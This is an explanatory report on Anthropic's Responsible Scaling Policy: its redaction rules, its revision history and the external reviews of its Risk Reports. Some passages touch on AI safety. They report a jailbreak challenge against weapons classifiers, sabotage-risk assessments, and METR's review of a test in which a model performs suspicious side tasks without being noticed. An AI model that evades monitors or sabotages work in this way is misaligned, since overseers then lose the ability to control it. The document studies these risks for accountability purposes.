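# Anthropic's position on publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy and redacting details

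## What Anthropic publishes, and its rule for what it leaves out

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the voluntary framework that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, uses to manage catastrophic risks from its own systems. Catastrophic risks are the most severe harms advanced AI might bring, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in effect since 8 July 2026. The RSP is separate from Anthropic's legal duties, and the company addresses laws such as California's SB 53 in other documents.

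Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company defined levels of AI capability, matched them to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It has rewritten the policy since, most heavily in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

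Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy in full, but only part of the evidence and safeguards behind its decisions (test results, security arrangements, the argument that a model's risks are acceptable). Version 3.4 requires the company to publish each new version of the policy on or before the day it takes effect and to log what changed from the previous one.

A fully public policy can still rely on unpublished material. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also kept a list of the specific capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. It considered the list sensitive and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry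 group.

### Why Anthropic publishes

The reason Anthropic gives most often for publishing its policy is that other companies might imitate it. In version 2.2, Anthropic hoped the policy would serve as "a prototype for other companies" and perhaps inform regulators. On its policy page, Anthropic says its goal since 2023 has been to offer an example that others might draw on when writing their own. Announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) called the mechanism a "race to the top", in which companies feel pressure to match one another's safeguards. It noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP.

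The other main reason is oversight. In 2025, Anthropic committed to releasing information "to enable examination of our actions". Its chief executive argued more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that sharing detailed risk analyses with the public would improve how society oversees AI. Anthropic also publishes because it expects that having to declare goals and grade itself on them in public will push its own teams to meet them.

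A rival that wants to copy the framework mostly needs the policy, which Anthropic publishes in full, but someone who wants to check whether Anthropic is right about a particular model needs the evidence, and that is where Anthropic makes its redactions. Redaction therefore hinders copying very little and makes checking considerably harder. Publishing the full policy is weak evidence that Anthropic is open about the decisions it makes under that policy.

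### From system cards to Risk Reports

Besides the policy itself, Anthropic publishes system cards (earlier called "model cards") alongside its models. Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic had to publish one for each significant new model, covering its capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses.

In October 2024 the company added two internal documents. A Capability Report gave test results and argued that a model was still far enough below each capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards became necessary. A Safeguards Report argued that existing protections met the required standard. Both went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who was in charge of carrying out the policy, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body separate from the board.

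Anthropic promised the public only summaries of the two reports, "not including sensitive details", when it deployed a model. If it held a model back from public release, it expected to share the evaluation details with a US government body. Within the company, staff with regular clearance received summaries, and a smaller group received a minimally redacted version.

The October 2024 entry on the policy page illustrates what an overview conveyed. Anthropic admitted there that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and said it believed the resulting risk was low. It added that its Capability Report disclosed these limitations, but it kept that report internal. The entry also described Anthropic's planned security controls only at a high level, so as not to compromise its defences.

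Anthropic disclosed more in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards against weapons misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work). It had not established that the model needed ASL-3, but could not rule it out. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) was a redacted copy of the internal Safeguards Report on misuse. The company said it had left out three kinds of content: proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses it was still refining.

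Anthropic still published substantial detail after making its redactions. It reported a public challenge in which people tried to get past classifiers, AI models that screen prompts and answers, and extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, four did so on all eight, taking an estimated 50 hours on average. Anthropic also acknowledged that the challenge tested earlier classifiers and that the deployed ones might be less robust. Outsiders can use this account because it gives the result, the sample and the test's main weakness.

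Security is a different matter. The public account of it came in a companion document, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), where the company described a selection from more than 100 new controls. Four of them get a paragraph or more:

- limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights, so that a thief would need long enough to be noticed
- a rule that anyone who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval
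- software that lets only approved programs run on company devices
- extra review of changes to sensitive code

Anthropic summarised other measures in a few lines per category, to save space and because security professionals would know them. It called the data limits preliminary and gave no figure for them. It wrote that outside auditors had made important suggestions about the design of its controls, but didn't say what the suggestions were. It did publish that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs, just inside the 5–10% that its standard anticipated. It withheld details of the weapons threats it had prioritised, to avoid making attempts at misuse more likely.

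A reader of the security half can confirm that Anthropic has a given kind of control but can learn almost nothing about how strong it is. Withholding that detail may well be right, since it would be most useful to the people the defences are meant to stop, but the public then has to take the company's conclusion on trust. A report that presents "selected" measures, unlike a redacted copy of a fuller original, has no marked gaps, so readers cannot tell which omissions were for secrecy and which for brevity.

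Anthropic later called its May 2025 Safeguards Report a "proto-Risk Report". Risk Reports, first published in February 2026, are now its main form of disclosure. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the company must publish one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and any internal models it has found pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A system card accompanies one release, while a Risk Report is meant to give an overall assessment of the threats Anthropic considers, its models' capabilities, its protections, the remaining risk and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition, presents its case on misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in eight numbered claims, then lists the argument's limitations.

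The other document new in 2026 is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic regards these as public targets rather than hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its weapons classifiers that would match everything its outside bounty hunters could find. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026 and kept the original wording in an archive. Anthropic also publishes the Roadmap "in redacted form", though all full-time employees can see it.

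### The redaction rule

For Risk Reports the rule is in section 3.5 of version 3.4. Anthropic will publish a public version and will "aim to minimize" the redactions in it. It then lists four grounds for removing material:

1. **Legal compliance.** Export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties may all forbid disclosure.
2. **Intellectual property.** This takes in technical details of models and training methods, trade secrets and "other confidential business information".
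3. **Public safety.** Anthropic may remove information that someone could exploit to cause harm.
4. **Privacy.** The company may protect the personal privacy of individuals.

The policy's list of reasons for redaction begins "include but are not limited to", so Anthropic can redact a passage for a reason the policy doesn't mention. The listed reasons are already broad. They include contractual obligations, which Anthropic chooses to take on, and confidential business information, which could cover most of what an AI company knows about its own models.

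Anthropic "will disclose the existence of each redaction" in the public version of a Risk Report. It only aims to give a brief justification, and warns that in many cases this will be very high-level. Anthropic added the disclosure requirement to its policy in July 2026, but says its previous Risk Report already met it. A disclosure can reveal very little. For example, one entry in the contents list of the February 2026 report reads "[Appendix redacted]", which shows that an appendix exists but doesn't give its subject. The requirement, in Section 3.5, covers only Risk Reports, and Anthropic has no similar requirement for the Roadmap.

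Section 3.5 also contains no test that weighs a redaction against what readers lose by it. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), a trial run for the later series, used such a test for commercially sensitive information, which it redacted only when the public benefit didn't justify revealing it. The report's other reason for redacting text was that it would directly increase the risk of misuse. The current policy leaves the weighing to outside reviewers, whom Anthropic asks to judge whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between its interests and society's interest in transparency. They give their opinion after the redactions are made, and Anthropic is not bound to restore anything.

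### Who sees which version

Anthropic prepares several versions of a Risk Report, and version 3.4 assigns them as follows.

| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The public | A version with redactions on any of the four grounds, or others, each one disclosed |
| All regular-clearance staff | A minimally redacted version |
| At least 200 employees | The final report, unredacted |
| The board and the LTBT | The underlying report with internal feedback, once the chief executive and RSO have approved it |
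| External reviewers | A version with only the cuts needed to obey legal prohibitions or preserve Anthropic's legal rights |

Until July 2026, Anthropic was supposed to give all regular-clearance staff the unredacted text. It narrowed the requirement to at least 200 people because some information was both material to its risk assessment and too sensitive to share throughout a growing company. It does not specify who these people must be. Anthropic cites this group as a check on its redactions, since employees who have read everything can object if the public version leaves out too much.

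Outside reviewers may therefore see more than most of the staff. Anthropic cannot withhold a passage from them merely because it is sensitive or might leak. It may divide the report among reviewers by expertise, as long as at least one of them reads each section. Reviewers must not reveal confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but the policy otherwise lets them publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on a private version of the August 2026 report.

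### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic says it will "work toward" comprehensive public review, but it must obtain one only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted. It can therefore publish a heavily redacted report on less capable models, or a largely unredacted report on a highly capable one, without outside review.

External review substitutes for public scrutiny, so it is needed most where the stakes are high and the public cannot judge for itself. The weak spot is a heavily redacted report on a model just below the line, because the policy does not require external review there. The policy's summary table could mislead readers because it lists external review among Anthropic's plans for models above the line without mentioning redaction. A footnote explains that the column only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy, so the two-part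 condition still applies.

"Highly capable" means that a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is that it sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities advance at twice the earlier rate (two years' progress in one), plausibly in large part because of automated research, with further acceleration likely. Anthropic itself judges whether a model qualifies ("if we conclude"). The policy doesn't say who at Anthropic decides this, but the chief executive and RSO have the last word on the overall risk assessment, so presumably they do.

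"Significantly redacted" means that the cuts remove information a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, leaving readers of the public version unable to meaningfully assess whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT makes this finding, rather than an outside researcher. The "or" suggests that any one of the four can make it alone.

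The LTBT comes closest to being an independent check on the process. It can request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report, whether or not the two conditions hold, though that review may be private. It must also approve the reviewers, who need relevant expertise, reasons to be candid and no financial interest in Anthropic. Once a review has begun, Anthropic must share the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the LTBT, and it asks for public commentary within 30 days.

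*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the automated-research threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, put that model below the threshold but described the assessment as uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's direction. The difference matters for the capability condition in the review rule, because the policy calls a *model* highly capable when it crosses the threshold, while one way to cross it depends on the pace of progress, which is not a property of any single model. On a narrow reading, Anthropic has met the threshold but still has no highly capable model, so even a significantly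 redacted report would not require outside review.

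## How the policy has been changed, and whether the changes were quiet

Anthropic can change its Responsible Scaling Policy without outside permission, but it has a procedure for doing so. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no vote on the text. Anthropic then publishes the new version by its effective date, with a changelog entry at the back.

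In May 2025 the journalist Garrison Lovely asked Anthropic what a commitment meant if the company could retract it without public scrutiny. In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Lovely reports that a spokesperson denied that Anthropic could update the policy at any time and pointed to this procedure. The procedure specifies who decides on changes but doesn't limit what they can remove. It also includes no waiting period or public comment, so Anthropic can publish a weaker rule on the day it takes effect.

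Anthropic has even loosened the notice requirement. In version 2.2 it promised to publish the new text "before any changes take effect", but version 3.4 also allows publication on the day they take effect. Anthropic did not mention this difference in any changelog entry.

Critics have called several revisions "quiet", which can mean that Anthropic didn't disclose a change, that it disclosed the change with little notice or prominence, or that it disclosed the change openly but broke a promise by making it. Pointing to a changelog answers only the first complaint.

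The table combines the changelog in version 3.4 with the list of versions on Anthropic's policy page, where 3.4 was still the latest on 13 November 2026. A redline is a copy of the text with the changes marked.

| Version | Effective | Main change | Changelog entry | Redline | Where announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 Sep 2023 | First version | "Initial version" | Not applicable | Public launch |
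| 2.0 | 15 Oct 2024 | Capability thresholds; less prescriptive testing rules | Detailed | No | News post, policy page |
| 2.1 | 31 Mar 2025 | New thresholds; promise about next-level evaluations dropped | Yes | No | Policy page |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Yes | Yes | Policy page |
| 3.0 | 24 Feb 2026 | Complete rewrite | Two sentences and a link | No | News post, policy page |
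| 3.1 | 2 Apr 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Policy page |
| 3.2 | 29 Apr 2026 | LTBT may request external reviews and must approve reviewers | Yes | Yes | Policy page |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Policy page |
| 3.4 | 8 Jul 2026 | Fewer staff guaranteed unredacted Risk Reports | Yes | Yes | Policy page |

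Anthropic keeps every old version online, so anyone can compare them, but it provides no redline for the two rewrites, where there is the most to compare. A redline of a complete rewrite might be close to unreadable, but that excuse doesn't apply to version 2.1, a short revision that removed a promise.

Some changes, such as those in version 3.2, strengthened the policy. Others loosened requirements that Anthropic had already failed to meet. Before version 2.0, Anthropic had finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline, and version 2.0 extended the interval to six months. The policy had also required tests to show a sixfold margin between current models and a dangerous threshold. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to show this, and version 2.0 dropped the number. Anthropic admitted both failures on its policy page when it changed the rules. It argued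 that the short interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones, and that nobody could yet estimate such a margin with confidence. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* presented the revision as the product of a year's experience. Anthropic disclosed all this, and its reasons are plausible, but the changes mean that missing a requirement can lead Anthropic to relax it.

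### Evaluations for the next safety level

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the next set of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete, the promise covered both the capability thresholds for ASL-4 and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching those thresholds. That way, by the time Anthropic had an ASL-3 model, it would know how to recognise one that needed stronger safeguards.

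In version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level's evaluations in advance. It wrote in the changelog that capability thresholds don't fall naturally into discrete levels, so keeping the promise would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Fifty-two days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

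Lovely wrote on the day of the release that Anthropic might have abandoned one of its earliest promises, because the current policy did not publicly define ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the policy did define the capability thresholds, and version 2.2 does include them. One is the ability to give substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. For that threshold, Anthropic left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards to a future update. The promise had also covered warning-sign evaluations, but Lovely found none in the policy.

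Anthropic did disclose this change, despite the charge that it hadn't. A copy of version 2.1 indexed on 2 April 2025, two days after it took effect, already includes the changelog entry in which Anthropic says it has "decided not to maintain" the commitment. Obsolete later amended its article to say that a redline linked from the policy page discussed the change, and a reader pointed to the changelog.

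The complaint about prominence is much stronger. On the policy page, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates". It mentioned the new duty to reconsider thresholds but not the promise this duty replaced, so someone who read only that summary would not have learned that Anthropic had removed a promise.

It is also unclear when the promise lapsed. The spokesperson first told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. In its changelog entry for that revision, Anthropic wrote that it no longer relies on tests specified in advance, but didn't mention the promise to define ASL-4. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it wrote that it was still working on thresholds that would require ASL-4. If the promise lapsed by October 2024, as the spokesperson's answer implied, Anthropic took more than five months to log its removal, but if it lapsed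 in March 2025, the company logged it on time. The wording of the March entry fits either reading.

### Insiders and the ASL-3 security standard

The ASL-3 security standard concerns the theft of model weights. Until May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so Anthropic did not have to show that it could stop them. Version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. A footnote defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has access to systems that process model weights, or can request it temporarily, regardless of skill.

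The main text still listed "internal employees" among the attackers the standard covered. Readers could learn only from the footnote that the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal a model.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected the day after the release, writing in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" was not how safety policies should work.

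Anthropic had given its reasons in the changelog. At the ASL-3 weapons threshold, the danger comes from many users having access to a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal a model. At the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research, it was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require stealing the model's weights.

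Greenblatt disputed both parts of this. He argued that a thief might want a valuable model for commercial reasons, and that the model could then spread to people who would misuse it. A stolen model that could automate research could also speed up a less careful developer's work. He pointed out that ASL-3 security would have to suffice until a model reached the ASL-4 thresholds, which he thought were very high.

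Greenblatt also questioned whether the change was small, since Anthropic had not published how many employees could obtain access or explained what "systems that process model weights" included. He added that the standard was still supposed to protect against organised cybercrime, though outside hackers commonly break in by taking over an insider's account. If the safeguards need not withstand misuse of an employee's access, it is unclear from what Anthropic has published how they would stop a criminal who had acquired that access.

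He also suspected, without claiming to have proved it, that Anthropic's security had not met the old standard. The policy required ASL-3 protections, or equivalent interim measures, as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed them, and he asked why the company would change the standard that week if its security was already compliant. Greenblatt allowed for innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. In the changelog, Anthropic argued that the lower standard was adequate but did not explain the timing. Its record with version 2.0 gives some support to both readings, since it relaxed rules it had failed to follow but also admitted the failures.

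Anthropic disclosed this change too. A copy of version 2.2 indexed on the day it took effect includes the changelog entry, and Greenblatt himself thanked Anthropic for a page that made changes easy to see. He added that other AI companies mostly had worse policies. The remaining complaint is that Anthropic gave too little notice. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company had foreseen, when it launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that the next ones might need ASL-3. It therefore had time to consult people outside the company on the insider question before the standard applied. Instead, it published what it called a "minor revision" to a footnote just over a week before the new release.

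### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic announced version 3.0 openly, in a long post published the day it took effect, and conceded there that parts of its original plan had failed. The complaint about the change is that it broke a promise, not that it was quiet.

In earlier versions, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, it replaced that commitment with separate company plans and industry-wide recommendations, but kept some conditional promises. For example, if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

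Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- Tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was enough to rule out a strong argument for low risk but not enough to prove high risk. An extended laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and turned towards competitiveness and growth.
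- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. It also argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged in the policy that this had not yet happened.

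The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and he asked why any other developer should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. In a follow-up post, he wrote that people had relied on those promises in making important decisions. Publicising the change well doesn't remove this harm, because someone who took a job at Anthropic or defended the company in public because of the old promise can't undo that by reading the new policy.

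Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, published a defence, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the day of the release. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He granted that readers could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast".

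The warning did exist, in a footnote to versions 2.1 and 2.2. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI and press the US government to regulate. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it replaced the whole rule rather than invoking this narrow exception.

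Not everyone at Anthropic presented the policy as provisional. One critic, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled that employees had described the RSP in almost every conversation as an explicit commitment and had told the critic to hold the company to it. This is one person's recollection, but it matches Anthropic's own phrase, "public commitment". Karnofsky's defence shows that a careful reader had reason to expect revisions, but Anthropic may still have made a promise that revisions could break.

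GovAI sided with Anthropic, with reservations. It thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow, and it valued the new Risk Reports and Roadmap, though both still relied largely on self-reporting. It worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic has reason to take that risk seriously, because it publishes the policy partly in the hope that others will copy it.

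GovAI's argument is a persuasive reason to change the policy before a crisis rather than during one. But changing it early also meant that the old commitment was never tested where keeping it would have been hardest. By Anthropic's account, ASL-3 had been feasible at reasonable cost, and the company withdrew the promise before reaching the levels it thought might be impossible to meet.

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's "race to the top" in an October 2026 reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Amodei said that, for safety, Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies controlled by the People's Republic of China. Holding back a frontier model is costly, so the delay is decent evidence that Anthropic will still give up revenue for safety after dropping its broader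 promise. But it is evidence of the company's present judgement, and critics of version 3.0 wanted a commitment that would hold if that judgement changed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the exchange, credits the company with bold and sometimes costly decisions but still considers its safety culture inadequate.

Anthropic publicised version 3.0 but never itemised what it had changed. The changelog entry is two sentences long and links to the announcement, which covers only the main themes. Anthropic weakened at least one promise about publication without mentioning it in either place. In version 2.2, it promised to periodically release information about internal reports of possible non-compliance with the policy. In version 3.4, it says only that it "may" give public notice of such a report, and only if it has substantiated the report and found a material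 safety risk. Risk Reports provide some of the same information, because Anthropic must describe in them any noteworthy departures from its stated safeguards. Even so, the weakening of this promise comes closer to an undisclosed change than any of the revisions that critics called quiet.

### Staff access to unredacted reports

Anthropic's guarantee of unredacted Risk Reports for all regular-clearance staff lasted less than five months. In version 3.4 of the policy, the company narrowed the guarantee to at least 200 employees, about five weeks before publishing its second Risk Report.

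Anthropic's reason for the change, that some of the material is sensitive, is an ordinary security concern, and staff still see more than they did under version 2.2, when most of them received only summaries. But the change weakens the check that employees provide on the public redactions, since fewer people are now guaranteed to have read everything. Without a rule for choosing the readers, the group could in principle consist mostly of people who helped to write or approve the report. Requiring the group to include staff from outside those teams would preserve more of the check without widening access.

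Anthropic handled the disclosure better than it had in 2025. It stated on the policy page that it no longer required sharing with all regular-clearance staff, gave the reason in the changelog and provided a redline. In April 2026 it had promised to log all further changes in both places.

Version 3.4 also revised the threshold for automated AI research, which helps determine when outside review is required. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough that the overall rate stayed constant or fell, because it intends the threshold to mark the start of rapid, self-reinforcing improvement. The company openly said that the threshold had been difficult to define, and it had already reworded it in version 3.1. Anthropic wrote on the policy page at the time that the 3.1 update did not significantly change the policy's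 substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

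## What has been redacted, and what outside reviewers said

Most of what the public knows about the content of Anthropic's redactions comes from METR, which has read several of the company's risk reports in fuller versions. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers applied four tests, as Anthropic had asked:

- scope: what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much
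- justification: whether METR agrees with the reasons Anthropic gave in public
- balance: whether the cuts are a fair compromise between Anthropic's interests and the public's
- materiality: whether any of the cuts bear on a point where METR disagrees with the report

As worded, the materiality test does not cover passages that METR needed in order to *agree* with Anthropic, but in practice METR pointed those out too.

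### The two sabotage reports

The pilot report of October 2025 covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR called the redactions relatively small. Anthropic had removed details of how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how those models differ between generations and how far some internal research had progressed. METR agreed that this material was commercially sensitive or open to misuse, and thought that publishing it would have brought little benefit or done harm. It found the redactions justified on balance. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could trust that the rest of the text was unaffected.

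METR recommended one change, a public summary of Anthropic's redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model and of the redacted details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Anthropic then added that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that accounts for better algorithms, without publishing the estimate itself. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the estimate, but it relied on redacted information when it agreed that the report's conclusion also held for Opus 4.1, so the public has to take METR's word for that.

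In March 2026, Anthropic sent METR an unredacted version of its next report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* lists five redactions, four labelled as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR broadly accepted the labels, but noted that one of the four intellectual property passages contained commercially sensitive information instead. It would have labelled the public safety passage "public safety and operational security". It also thought Anthropic could release part of one passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

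These are small complaints, and the two reviews are good evidence that Anthropic was not using redactions in 2025 and early 2026 to hide a weak case. They are weaker evidence about what Anthropic left out of the reports altogether. It answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about Opus 4.6 privately, and METR did not assess whether those answers belonged in the report. Some of the answers were important. Anthropic told METR that its scan for training tasks that rewarded a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. It also said that a test of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, so the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

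Readers know about both problems because METR published them. Neither would show up in a count of redactions.

METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in May and did not think that Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. The company had cited a survey of how its staff used the models, which METR considered poor evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied an unpublished supplement with the survey questions, an internal review and some results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration. By then, the main open question about Anthropic's models was how much they were speeding up the company's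 own work, and much of the evidence on it was private.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. It put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

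Brinsa also reports that METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement accurately summarized the central estimate. But a doubling in the rate of progress is one of the two ways to meet the RSP's threshold for automated AI research, and the estimate is too rough to show whether the rate has doubled. In its review of the section, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic had privately allowed for much the same possibility. The sentence admitting this contains no method and no precise figure, so it is hard to see how a competitor could have used it. This is the clearest known case where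 the public version gave readers a more reassuring picture than the private one with no obvious secret to protect.

The same report also included disclosures that reflected badly on Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month period in which the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on exchanges with contractors. Anthropic also gave itself a worse safety assessment than in February.

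Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. His approval depended on the assumption that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic's disclosure of the classifier lapse is decent evidence for that assumption, since a company that redacted whatever embarrassed it would have redacted the lapse. But knowing about the lapse has no commercial value to a rival, so its disclosure is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats information that is both worrying and commercially valuable, such as the speed of its research.

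METR reviewed the report's section on misaligned models separately, in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes to wording and methodology after Anthropic's feedback and changed none of their conclusions. A veto is still a lot of power for the subject of a review to have, and the RSP does not give Anthropic such broad power over the external reviews the policy requires. The reviewers had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

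### METR's assessment of 5 November

The largest dispute over redaction concerns METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The RSP's redaction rule covers Anthropic's Risk Reports, so a separate agreement governed this study. Under that agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, even if none of the RSP's listed grounds applied. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended significantly on that material.

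METR had unusually deep access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

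Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with clear instructions and gradable results) about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

| Measure | Speed relative to the earlier period |
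|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggested that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier models were scored too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Brinsa points out that the confidence interval in the main analysis covers only uncertainty in each model's score, and METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

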